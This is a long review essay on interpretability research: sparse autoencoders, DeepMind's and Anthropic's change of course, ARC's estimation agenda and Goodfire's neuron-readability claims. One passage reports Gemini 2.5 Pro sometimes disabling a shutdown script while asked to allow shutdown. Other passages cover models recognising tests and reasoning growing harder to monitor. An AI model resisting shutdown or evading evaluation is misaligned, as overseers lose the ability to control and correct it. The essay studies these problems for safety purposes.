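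One task is weak evidence about a general method. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page or whether an athlete played basketball. It considered whether a practitioner who already has five standard kinds of classifier would benefit from adding SAE probes. On each task, the practitioner picks the method that does best on one set of examples, then measures its accuracy on another set. With plenty of data, the practitioner picked SAE probes on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding them made the average result slightly worse. This can happen because some methods do best on the first set by luck.

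The researchers then tested conditions in which they expected SAEs to have an advantage. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one of the two answers rare, and mislabeled up to half of the examples. SAE probes gave no meaningful benefit on average in any of these conditions. In a final test, the researchers changed the prompts, for example by translating them into another language or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. SAE probes often performed worse than ordinary probes on the changed prompts.

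Some early successes also disappeared against stronger baselines. SAE probes had seemed better at detecting properties spread over many tokens, until Kantamneni and colleagues built a better ordinary probe for that purpose. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe their results as "substantially more negative" than those they had reported a few months earlier. They also warn that newer SAEs, which reconstruct activations more accurately, may not be better at practical tasks.

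SAEs might still have been good for steering. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making a model include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers to unrelated instructions. Christopher Potts, a co-author, defended interpretability against its sceptics later that year. The study sampled 500 concepts for each of four places in two Gemma models. A language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which gives low grades extra weight. Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of the three gives zero.

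Prompting, which means asking the model to include the concept, worked best. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, came second. SAEs did worse than even a steering vector computed as the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. Wu and colleagues' own new method, which learns from labelled examples, was the only one based on the model's internals that could compete with prompting and fine-tuning.

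Prompting is a weaker alternative to SAEs when a model may ignore an instruction or recognise its purpose. Even then, SAEs have to work better than ordinary steering to be useful. When Anthropic's researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to stop it recognising tests, SAEs did no better than a vector computed from a single pair of prompts.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly rebuts AxBench, which had relied on existing labels for the latents, so a useful latent with a bad label could count as a failure. When Jørgensen and Hansen selected and labelled latents with their own procedure, SAEs performed nearly as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute. This suggests that the labels were part of the problem. However, the procedure is supervised, so it needs examples of the concept, and anyone with such examples can also train a probe or compute a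 steering vector. It therefore gives up the main attraction of SAEs, which was that they could find concepts without such examples.

### What researchers still use SAEs for

SAEs do better when researchers don't know what they are looking for. While preparing their test, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best latents for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. They checked the data and found that some of the harmless prompts were questions, while all the harmful ones were instructions. An ordinary probe could have scored well by detecting questions, and the team isn't sure it would have noticed the problem without the SAE. They fixed the data before comparing the methods, so the SAE contributed to the ordinary probe's success.

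Simple methods compete with SAEs here too. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws by looking at the texts that an ordinary probe scored highest. Still, the DeepMind team credits SAEs with some discoveries, including that a model represents whether it knows facts about a given person or thing. Nanda (2025), in the conference talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, called SAEs "pretty great" for coming up with unexpected hypotheses, but said they lose to "dumb things like steering vectors and linear probes" for detecting or manipulating a concept that researchers already have in mind.

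DeepMind's team mentions an exception, a study in which SAEs seemed better at detecting personal information in text, although they did worse when all the text was in English.

SAEs remain in use in 2026. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), informal research notes from June, calls them "a valuable tool" and introduces turn-averaged SAEs, a variant for studying whole turns of a conversation. In October, however, Cammarata of Goodfire argued that researchers can study a model's own neurons directly, without needing a second network to untangle them. Few people now expect SAEs to provide a complete list of what a model represents.

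### Google DeepMind's change of course

Smith and colleagues scaled back their SAE research because of both their own results and other groups' poor results on different tasks. They reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find cases where they beat simple methods. They suggested that the field had invested too much in the technique, but did not claim that SAEs were useless.

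In December 2025, the team went much further, announcing in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up on reverse-engineering whole networks and would work on specific safety problems instead. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that Nanda has come to consider the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead".

Approximation error in SAEs was only one of the obstacles. When researchers switch off one part of a network, other parts often compensate, so an ablation can make an important part look unimportant. Explaining a single pass through the network is also not enough to explain the behaviour of AI agents, which depends on long sequences of randomly chosen tokens and on the results of using tools.

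The team's general impression is that networks contain some clear structure, which explains the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Researchers have made progress in understanding the clear structure but very little in understanding the rules of thumb.

The new approach starts with a safety goal, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when they are being tested. Researchers can't study future models, so they choose a proxy task, which can be measured on today's models and should track progress towards the goal. For example, they might try to suppress test recognition in a current model. A proxy task can also test researchers' understanding of a model. If they think they know why it acted deceptively, they can predict which small change to the prompt will stop the deception, then try that change.

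Proxy tasks have the same weakness as reconstruction scores, because researchers can get better at the task without getting closer to the goal. The team gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now", which could score very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception entirely. So the team advises researchers to keep looking for ways a method could succeed at the proxy task but fail at the real goal.

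It also advises trying the simplest methods first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer environment when it learned that it would be shut down before finishing. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown, which looks like self-preservation. The researchers began by reading the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they made clear in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they didn't need to examine its internals.

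Finally, the team limits open-ended exploration. Its researchers may follow their curiosity for a set period, ideally about two weeks, and then have to find a task that shows whether they have learned anything real. If they can't find one, the team recommends extending the period at most once.

The DeepMind team's leading example of success only partly supports these rules. It is better evidence for checking results against objective tasks than for planning research around proxy tasks. Lindsey's five-person group at Anthropic, which steered Claude Sonnet 4.5, worked mostly by following its curiosity. Lindsey found objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not particularly helpful along the way. DeepMind's team acknowledges this and calls the group "unusually successful" at exploratory work, but doubts that most researchers could do the same.

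The team also admits that much of what it now proposes isn't mechanistic interpretability in the usual sense. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 work used the model's internals mainly to control it rather than understand it, and the shutdown investigation didn't use internals. In a comment on the post, Dan Hendrycks, a longtime critic of the field, thanked Nanda for changing course openly and called the outcome "entirely foreseeable".

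### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team kept its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks for longer than the other team did, but its priorities shifted during 2026. Lindsey writes, in agreement with the other team, that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, whereas translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable.

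DeepMind's team emphasised how little the ambitious work had achieved, but Lindsey puts more weight on new demand. When a model misbehaves, a company has to work out what it was "thinking" and explain the cause in terms outsiders can follow. Anthropic's interpretability researchers have recently spent much of their time on such investigations, including one into an incident during cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute.

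Another reason is that reading a model's written reasoning is becoming less reliable. Besides the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, Lindsey cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

This strengthens the practical case for interpretability even if the tools don't improve. For many safety jobs, the baseline has been to read what the model writes, which was enough to solve the puzzle in the shutdown experiment. A probe that adds nothing when a model writes out its plans could provide the only warning when the plans aren't written out. But a probe's accuracy may also fall as models do more reasoning internally, so researchers have to test it on the new models.

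Anthropic's team still does basic science on how models think and how they generalise from their training, but it looks for explanations at several levels instead of trying to break everything down into its smallest parts.

### The case for staying ambitious

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who previously worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, objected that the reasoning in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* could steer people away from the most important discoveries. He argued that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had come up with them. If they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years, they might have worked on something else. Ngo worried that much of AI safety research no longer aims at the kind of understanding that could solve the problem, although he later clarified that pragmatic interpretability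 was not his main target.

Another commenter replied that "the vast, vast majority of progress in the world" comes from incremental work. That is probably true, but a rare breakthrough can be worth more than many small advances. DeepMind's team concedes that undirected research may produce the biggest discoveries and says that its own members disagree about how much of it to do. The team thinks that some researchers should pursue it, but that too many already do because most people in the field enjoy it more. It concludes that the next researcher to choose a direction should probably choose practical work. It also points out that researchers can keep working on a hard problem under a two-week limit by trying a different approach when the two weeks are up.

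The strength of this argument depends on how much time remains. The team thinks there is a substantial chance that artificial general intelligence will arrive within two to five years of its post, and it especially values work that would be useful in that period. Darwin spent about twenty years on his theory before publishing it. If the deadline is 2028, a similar programme would finish too late, however good the result. If AI developers manage to slow down, the case for slow research gets stronger.

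*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critical post from 2026, raises a different objection. Interpretability methods take substantial resources to build and run, and pragmatists compare them with black-box methods that don't. The work that survives will therefore be whatever did well on the chosen measure, whether or not it improves anyone's understanding of the model. The post criticizes natural language autoencoders as an example, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given sentence, and the sentence may describe a thought that the model never had.

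This warning is reasonable, because a field that funds only the methods that work best today will stop funding methods that might work better later. But it is still fair to compare interpretability with simpler methods, because someone deciding whether to release a model should use whatever works best. Without such comparisons, researchers spent a year improving SAEs on measures that turned out to have little to do with usefulness.

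Another concern is that if future AI works very differently from current language models, lessons about steering a 2026 model may be worthless, whereas basic principles might carry over. DeepMind's team replies that this concern applies to nearly all experimental safety research. The team expects dangerous systems to resemble current ones if they arrive soon, and it doubts that anyone can tell in advance which basic findings will last. It adds that much existing interpretability work doesn't transfer well either. For researchers who expect a big change, it recommends topics that have stayed relevant across different designs, such as superposition.

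At least one group has stayed ambitious. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, wants to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic without seeing it happen. Testing alone can't do this for rare failures. If a model fails catastrophically on one prompt in a billion, a million random tests have a 99.9% chance of finding nothing, but a popular model may receive a billion prompts in a day.

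*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the intended alternative. Researchers would record structure as the model acquires it during training, and use it to improve an estimator, a procedure that calculates how the model behaves across a whole range of inputs instead of running it on each one. The estimator would give a probability of catastrophic failure, which developers would then train the model to reduce. ARC's guiding idea, the Matching Sampling Principle, is roughly that such estimates should be at least as accurate as those from random tests using the same amount of compute.

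If this worked, it would do something no probe or steering vector can. But Winer calls it a "hoped-for pipeline", and it seems very unlikely to be ready for leading models by mid-2028. Unlike the approach DeepMind gave up on, ARC's depends more on an accurate number than on an explanation people can read, so the failure of SAEs isn't strong evidence against it.

### Which kind of optimism the changes count against

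The two changes of course are strong evidence that researchers will not soon be able to explain most of what happens inside a leading model. DeepMind and Anthropic had the models, the computing power and some of the field's best researchers, and both teams had wanted to achieve this. Ho's premise that unsupervised methods will improve with computing power has also lost its main example and now depends largely on methods that translate activations into text.

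They are not evidence against more modest hopes. Both teams are still working on models' internals, and both think that incomplete understanding can help with real safety problems. Their expert opinion carries some weight, but they have also spent years learning to work with internals and may favor problems that suit those skills. Smith and colleagues acknowledged this about SAEs, writing that "we have a hammer and are looking for a nail". DeepMind's team chooses problems partly based on where its skills give it an advantage, so its continued interest can't replace results on particular tasks.

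The practical approach also has a drawback, mainly for release decisions. DeepMind's team is willing to ignore the messy rules of thumb in a network, or to put limits on how much they matter, but anyone arguing for a model's release also has to consider what those rules might do.

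## Goodfire's claim that neurons are already readable

Researchers built SAEs because they believed a model's own neurons were too tangled to read. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that this belief was mistaken in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he calls a working hypothesis. His main claims are that researchers misread the evidence for tangled neurons and that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights.

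Cammarata helped create the belief he is attacking. He co-wrote the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous, and in 2023 he started a project at OpenAI that used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2. The project could explain about 1.7% of them by its most generous measure.

If Cammarata's current view is right, researchers can do without SAEs and their reconstruction errors. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

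### A second look at the cat-and-car neuron

The famous neuron belongs to InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. Cammarata now thinks it detects a shape, which DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, describes as a sharp V that opens outwards. Foxes' faces and some flames and jets of water also excite the neuron, while rounded shapes suppress it.

Researchers used to study such neurons with an algorithm that adjusts an image until it excites the neuron as much as possible. The journalist 高 (2026) explains in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* that the algorithm tended to add whiskers and fur that had little to do with the neuron's function, because InceptionV1's training images included so many cats and dogs. Cammarata's team made the algorithm stay closer to the activations that real photographs produce, and also looked at what suppressed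 the neuron most.

The 2020 paper also showed a car detector feeding into a set of "dog" neurons. Cammarata and Chris Olah took this to mean that the network was storing "car" in a combination of dog neurons, for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published example of such a circuit. 高 reports that Cammarata's team now thinks the "dog" neurons detect symmetrical objects that face the camera, and that later neurons for both cars and dogs use that information.

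These corrections are weaker evidence against superposition than they seem. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can respond to unrelated things without any superposition. Suppose a network has two neurons and represents two features by the directions (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7). Both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are perpendicular and there are no more features than neurons. The cat-and-car neuron was therefore never strong evidence for superposition, so explaining it away doesn't weaken the case much.

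It may also be too easy to find a new description that fits all the old examples. In 2009, researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparent signs of emotional processing, because they had not corrected for making many comparisons. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, 2025) warn that several interpretability methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. To check the V-shape account, researchers should predict the neuron's response to new images and see whether they can find an equally good description of a random mixture of neurons.

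### Recursive generalization

Cammarata's retrained models are better evidence than his new reading of old examples. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. He trained a newer design, ConvNeXt, at a similar size on the same images, and found that 99–100% of its last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. He concludes that InceptionV1's late layers were incoherent because of flaws in its design rather than a shortage of neurons.

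Readability therefore also depends on the network's design. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, a study of the older image classifier AlexNet, found that neurons were harder to understand than directions computed from many neurons, and gave a less complete explanation. Cammarata would expect this of an old network. But if engineers made networks more readable by accident, they could also accidentally undo that.

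Superposition implies that a network with too few neurons will use the same neuron for unrelated things, since things that rarely occur together rarely interfere. Cammarata's rival account is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts by responding to one pattern and spreads to neighbouring ones. In a language model, he found a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and later "do it yourself", where those two letters never appear side by side. Anyone who saw the neuron respond to "iy" and "do it yourself" but missed the "diy" step would call it polysemantic.

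The difference matters for safety because someone who knows one thing a neuron responds to can reasonably guess the others only if they are related. If they aren't, a neuron known to respond to recipes might also respond to bribery, and nobody would think to check for that.

To compare the two accounts, Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. All 10 were reportedly readable, but each responded to a wider range of features. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten that had each detected curves at a particular angle. He also trained networks across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the small networks, a single neuron responds to many kinds of car, while in the larger ones separate neurons respond to particular kinds.

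This is a success for his account, though perhaps not on the hardest case. In Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, superposition appeared when features were rare, but curves are among the most common things in photographs. A better test would be a layer that has to represent many rare, unrelated concepts with fewer neurons than concepts.

The claim is also hard to refute because "related" is a vague word. If any number of small steps is allowed, a chain of associations can connect almost any two things. Cammarata's best answer is that he has watched neurons grow during training and seen the pattern everywhere he looked. If other researchers can predict a neuron's next offshoot before it appears, the theory will have much stronger support.

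### What the 90% counts

For language models, Cammarata's main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. His team estimated that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The team found similar results in much larger models, including Kimi K3.

The audit treats a neuron's positive and negative outputs as separate units, called poles. A neuron that represents one thing when its output is positive and something unrelated when it is negative could therefore count as two clean poles. Even if every pole is clean, understanding a neuron requires knowing what it represents in both cases.

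Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on where researchers set their thresholds. For example, one neuron activates strongly for the *Titanic* and weakly for other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. The neuron has one role if researchers count only its strong activations, but several related roles if they include the weak ones, and they then have to decide whether "technology of the *Titanic*'s time" is one thing or many. In samples restricted to strong activations, about 97% of cases were not arbitrary mixtures, but these samples were small.

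How researchers define a "strong" activation also matters. Suppose a neuron responds to the *Titanic*, which comes up in one token out of 100,000. If researchers inspect the 0.1% of tokens that activate the neuron most, 99% of those tokens will be about something else, and the neuron will look messy. If they inspect only activations above half the neuron's maximum, it may look perfectly clean. Cammarata prefers to judge each neuron by its own range of activity rather than by a standard cut-off.

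Using a high activation cut-off is risky if weaker activations serve separate functions. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2026) found that neurons highly important for particular concepts were consistently polysemantic. Different concepts tended to produce activations of different sizes, with little overlap between them. A high cut-off would therefore select one of such a neuron's concepts and hide the rest.

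Errors in the tools can also make the count too low. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's activations seemed unrelated because the auditing tool looked only at earlier text and missed that the next word was "boat". Cammarata included the overall percentage partly because early reviewers felt lost without one, and he advises against taking it as precise. As DeepTech深科技 points out, it also isn't comparable with the 1.7% from 2023, because the model, the tools and the standard of success have all changed.

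### How a gated neuron works

A more technical paper followed on 10 November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, another open model from Alibaba. Its neurons are more complicated than GPT-2's. A neuron in GPT-2 multiplies its input by one list of weights and passes the result through a simple function. A gated neuron has two lists, called the gate and up weights:

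activation = SiLU(gate · x) × (up · x)

Here x is the list of numbers that the neuron reads, and the dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding the results. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) calls the second list the value weights and gives the function as SiLU(t) = t/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). The function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero.

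| gate · x | up · x | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 7.86 |
| 4 | −2 | −7.86 |
| −4 | 2 | −0.14 |
| −4 | −2 | 0.14 |

The gate controls whether the neuron fires strongly, and the up weights control the sign of its activation, so it makes sense to study the positive and negative poles separately. The neuron multiplies a fixed list of output weights by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, so a negative activation pushes the stream in exactly the opposite direction to a positive one.

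*Revenge of Monosemanticity* also suggests why such neurons might specialise. Its experiments used artificial data divided into clusters, each with its own rule for making predictions. The networks learned the clusters and their rules together, and those with gated neurons needed less data to do so than those with ordinary neurons.

### Switching off the weakest activations

Tigges and colleagues wanted to know how many neurons matter at any moment. Their model is a mixture of experts, so each layer's MLP consists of many small MLPs called experts. For each token, a router chooses a few experts to run, and a shared expert always runs.

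In each layer, the chosen experts contain 4,096 neurons. The researchers kept the 320 with the strongest activations on each token and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. This means that, on ordinary text, most of a neuron's influence comes from its strongest activations, which are also the ones researchers can describe best. It doesn't mean that most of the model is useless, since the strongest neurons differ from token to token.

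A 2.9% rise is small but not negligible. By the same rough conversion as in Bushnaq's criticism of SAEs, a model whose loss rose from 2.0 to 2.06 would perform like one trained with about a third of the computing power. That is much better than the SAE in the earlier example, which made the model perform like one trained with 3% of the computing power.

An average over ordinary text can also hide damage to a particular ability. Tigges and colleagues describe restoring the model's reasoning by bringing back "double-negative" activations, presumably those where the gate and up results are both negative, as in the last row of the table. These activations are weak, and researchers find weak activations the hardest to describe. They may therefore be missing activations that matter for reasoning, which safety teams most want to read.

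### Larger models need more neurons

In a reply to Goodfire, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested whether the result holds for other models by measuring how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. On each token, the smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its roughly 37,000 neurons, and the largest needed 21.5% of about 1.3 million.

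| Model family | Sizes, in weights | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

A falling share suggests that neurons in larger models are more selective, which supports Cammarata. But the amount there is to read depends on the number, not the share. At one second per neuron, reading the labels for a single token in the largest Gemma model would take a person more than three days nonstop. Agents can read much faster, and most of those neurons won't matter for any particular question. Still, having a short description of each neuron doesn't provide a concise account of what the model is doing.

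inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's headline figure depends on what it leaves out. Tigges and colleagues never switched off any of the shared expert, and once its neurons count too, their model keeps about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. The arithmetic fits a shared expert of 512 neurons per layer, since 320 + 512 is 832, or 18% of 4,608. By ranking all the neurons together, inneratom-ai could reduce the share to 12% within the same limit on loss. So the activity is sparse, but less so than the original figure suggests.

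The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends an expert only tokens about law, that expert's neurons will respond only to law, even if they would also respond to other topics. inneratom-ai checked two mixture-of-experts models by replacing the router's groups with groups from a simple clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. It hasn't yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where a token's identity has much less effect on which experts run. It also hasn't tested Cammarata's 90% figure, but it plans to publish a labelling study of that next.

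### Jobs found from circuits

Even if few neurons matter on each token, each neuron might have dozens of functions. To look for these functions, Tigges and colleagues identified the earlier parts of the model that drove a neuron when it fired on a given text, and the later parts that used its output. They called these parts the neuron's subcircuit for that text, and grouped similar subcircuits into "modes".

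This can group texts that look unrelated. A neuron is plausibly doing the same job in two texts if the same earlier neurons activate it and the same later neurons use its output in the same way. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode responsible for nearly all of their causal effect. The rest usually had a few modes that the researchers could identify.

Grouping by effect improves on looking for a theme in twenty texts, and Tigges and colleagues also use random directions as a baseline. But a rare mode can still be very important. One of their neurons responds to Colorado and has a rare second mode for tornadoes. The tornado mode is harmless, but a summary that gives only the dominant mode would miss it, just as it would miss a rare mode for something dangerous.

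### Whether the descriptions predict anything

In the last set of tests, research agents studied each neuron and wrote a description of it. Tigges and colleagues then gave a separate judge model the description and some passages of text, and had the model predict which passages would make the neuron fire. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

Random text is an easy comparison because few random passages mention Colorado or anywhere near it. A judge could do very well on the Colorado neuron with the description "places in the western United States", and only passages about Utah or Arizona would reveal that the description was too broad. Safety work needs this precision because a neuron for deceiving someone is a useful warning sign, but a neuron for any discussion of deception would also fire on detective novels.

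Cammarata's essay includes a harder test on 200 randomly chosen neurons. DeepTech深科技 reports that agents used the descriptions to write passages that should activate a neuron, and others with similar meanings that should not. For the descriptions that the team could properly evaluate, 76% of the passages meant to activate the neuron did so strongly, as did 11% of the others. With equal numbers of each, a little over 82% of the predictions would be right. That is still a good result, but a monitor that wrongly flagged 11% of similar-looking conversations would be of limited use by itself.

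Scores also depend heavily on which model writes the description and which activations are tested. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) used an older model, GPT-4o-mini, to describe 100 neurons and then classify new examples by whether they activated the neuron. The activating examples included weaker activations as well as the strongest. Neurons in an ordinary model scored about 0.61, where guessing would give 0.5, while neurons in a model designed to use few at a time scored 0.866. Today's agents write much better descriptions than GPT-4o-mini did, so the low score may reflect the descriptions more than the neurons.

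Predicting whether a neuron fires is easier than predicting how strongly. In another test, Tigges and colleagues switched off a neuron and replaced its activations with ones that a judge had predicted, token by token, from the neuron's description. This undid 73% of the damage that any replacement could undo. For example, if switching off a neuron raises the loss by 0.10 and the best possible replacement would undo 0.08 of that, 73% recovery means undoing about 0.058.

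This is the most convincing of the tests, because the description has to stand in for the neuron inside the working model. But it applies only to strong activations and to neurons that the researchers replace one at a time. A model's answer depends on many thousands of neurons, and errors of 27% in each could partly cancel out or build up from layer to layer. Replacing a few thousand neurons at once would show which happens.

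The agents could also write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is strong evidence that the descriptions capture what activates a neuron most. The test can't reveal a function that the description leaves out, because the agent would have no reason to write about it.

The blogger testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a friendly reply to both Goodfire works, that any such result depends on the text researchers use. People want interpretability most for situations nobody anticipated, so the blogger would like to see tests on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model has to learn within the prompt. The blogger suggests judging an explanation by whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Descriptions that work on encyclopaedia articles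 may fail on a prompt designed to confuse the model, as SAE-based probes did when DeepMind's team tried them on unfamiliar jailbreaks.

### Superposition in the stream but not in the neurons

Cammarata sometimes writes as though superposition and readable neurons can't both exist, but Linsefors (2026) suggests how they could in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. She believes that well-trained models working near full capacity compress features into overlapping directions in the residual stream, but not in the neurons.

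The stream needs compression much more. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons in its 32 layers, and all of them write to a stream of 4,096 numbers, or 112 neurons per number. The stream also has to carry whatever the attention heads copy. Linsefors argues that if the neurons used overlapping features too, the interference would create too much noise, and that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile.

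She also draws on parameter decomposition, a technique for splitting up weights that Goodfire has been developing since at least June 2025, when Bushnaq and colleagues published *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*. The weights in each part of a network form a table of numbers. Researchers write this table as a sum of many simpler tables, called subcomponents, and train them so that they add up to the original weights and most can be switched off on any one input without changing the output. Subcomponents that the model never needs are called dead, and the rest are called alive.

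If an MLP used superposition to carry out more separate computations than it has neurons, it should have more live subcomponents than neurons. Linsefors points out that VPD, a recent version of the technique, found fewer. This is useful evidence because VPD doesn't treat neurons as the natural units. But if VPD merges several computations into one subcomponent or misses rare ones, its count will be too low.

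If Linsefors is right, neurons are a good place to read a model, but researchers who work with the residual stream, including most who use probes and steering, still have to deal with overlapping features. Goodfire doesn't expect neurons to be enough. Its chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, predicts in Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that researchers will need several tools. He considers MLPs already fairly tractable, but thinks attention may need parameter decomposition and the residual stream may need another method.

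### Evidence from outside Goodfire

Other researchers had returned to neurons before Cammarata's essay. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026), a study from Stanford and the non-profit research lab Transluce, traced how models make verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". A circuit of about 100 neurons was enough for this task, and neuron circuits were as small and accurate as circuits of SAE features. The study also found groups of neurons that handle the intermediate steps when a model has to combine several facts to answer a question.

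Their result undermines one of the main reasons for training SAEs. Researchers had accepted the reconstruction error because they expected features to give much simpler circuits than neurons would. If the circuits are equally simple, there is little reason to accept the error.

Research at Anthropic provides further support. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. A neuron can look polysemantic from what makes it fire but add the same concept each time. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and it adds "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

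In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons detect harmful text better than keyword searches do, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also report that neurons can be used to steer models about as well as trained methods can, and that they help auditors find hidden behaviours. Neurons have a better record than SAEs on similar tasks, and they need no extra training or labels. But a company that already has labelled examples of harmful text would usually do better to train a classifier.

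Some researchers who work with neurons don't think the single neuron is the right unit of analysis. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva build features from groups of neurons because a single neuron often encodes several concepts. Their approach is compatible with much of what Goodfire has found, but it means giving up on reading a model one neuron at a time.

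### Hunch, hype or small update

The essay caused great excitement online. According to 高, an OpenAI researcher who posts as roon called it an important moment in the history of science. MIT Technology Review interviewed Cammarata and reported several cooler reactions, which the news summary *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) paraphrases. Christopher Potts thought the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression.

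Potts's comment deserves to be taken seriously because he has spent years defending the field against its sceptics. But he made it before the companion paper came out, and that paper's tests are stronger evidence than a hunch. Nanda's view fits the later evidence better, since his team had already concluded that networks contain some clear structure alongside a long tail of messy rules. Goodfire has found more clear structure than many people expected, but it hasn't explained the messy rules.

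Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% refer to different things. Cammarata counts neuron poles whose function someone can describe. Hilton's group has the much more demanding aim of calculating how a network will behave from its weights, without running it. By that standard, a label such as "fires on Colorado" explains almost nothing, because nobody can use it to calculate what the network will do next. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, reports beating random sampling at this kind of calculation, but only for networks whose weights are still random, and expects trained networks to be much harder. Hilton's 0.01% is not a measurement, since there is no agreed way to count the whole of a model's inner workings.

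### From neurons to plans

Cammarata accepts that some readers have taken his claims too far, and that it is unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. In November, his colleagues published a study that begins to address the second point, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026). They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts, recorded which neurons most influenced the next word, and looked for groups that kept appearing together.

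After the word "an", one group of six neurons in six layers promotes words that start with a vowel. On average, the model gave the most likely next word a probability of 0.57 in these cases, and switching off the six neurons changed that probability by 0.42. When the researchers instead kept the six, along with four neurons that are almost always active, and switched off all the other neurons in those layers, about 86,000, the probability changed by only 0.08. Switching off any one of the six had almost no effect because the others compensated, so someone testing neurons one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered.

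This is an excellent explanation of a small behaviour. The researchers found thousands of other groups that do things like close brackets, complete the phrase "each other", copy a file name from earlier in the text and add numbers. But on new prompts, they could use the groups to explain the contribution of at least one of the model's 32 layers in only 10.3% of cases, and of at least twelve layers in 3.3%. On the other prompts, either the computation is spread over too many neurons or the method failed to find the right group.

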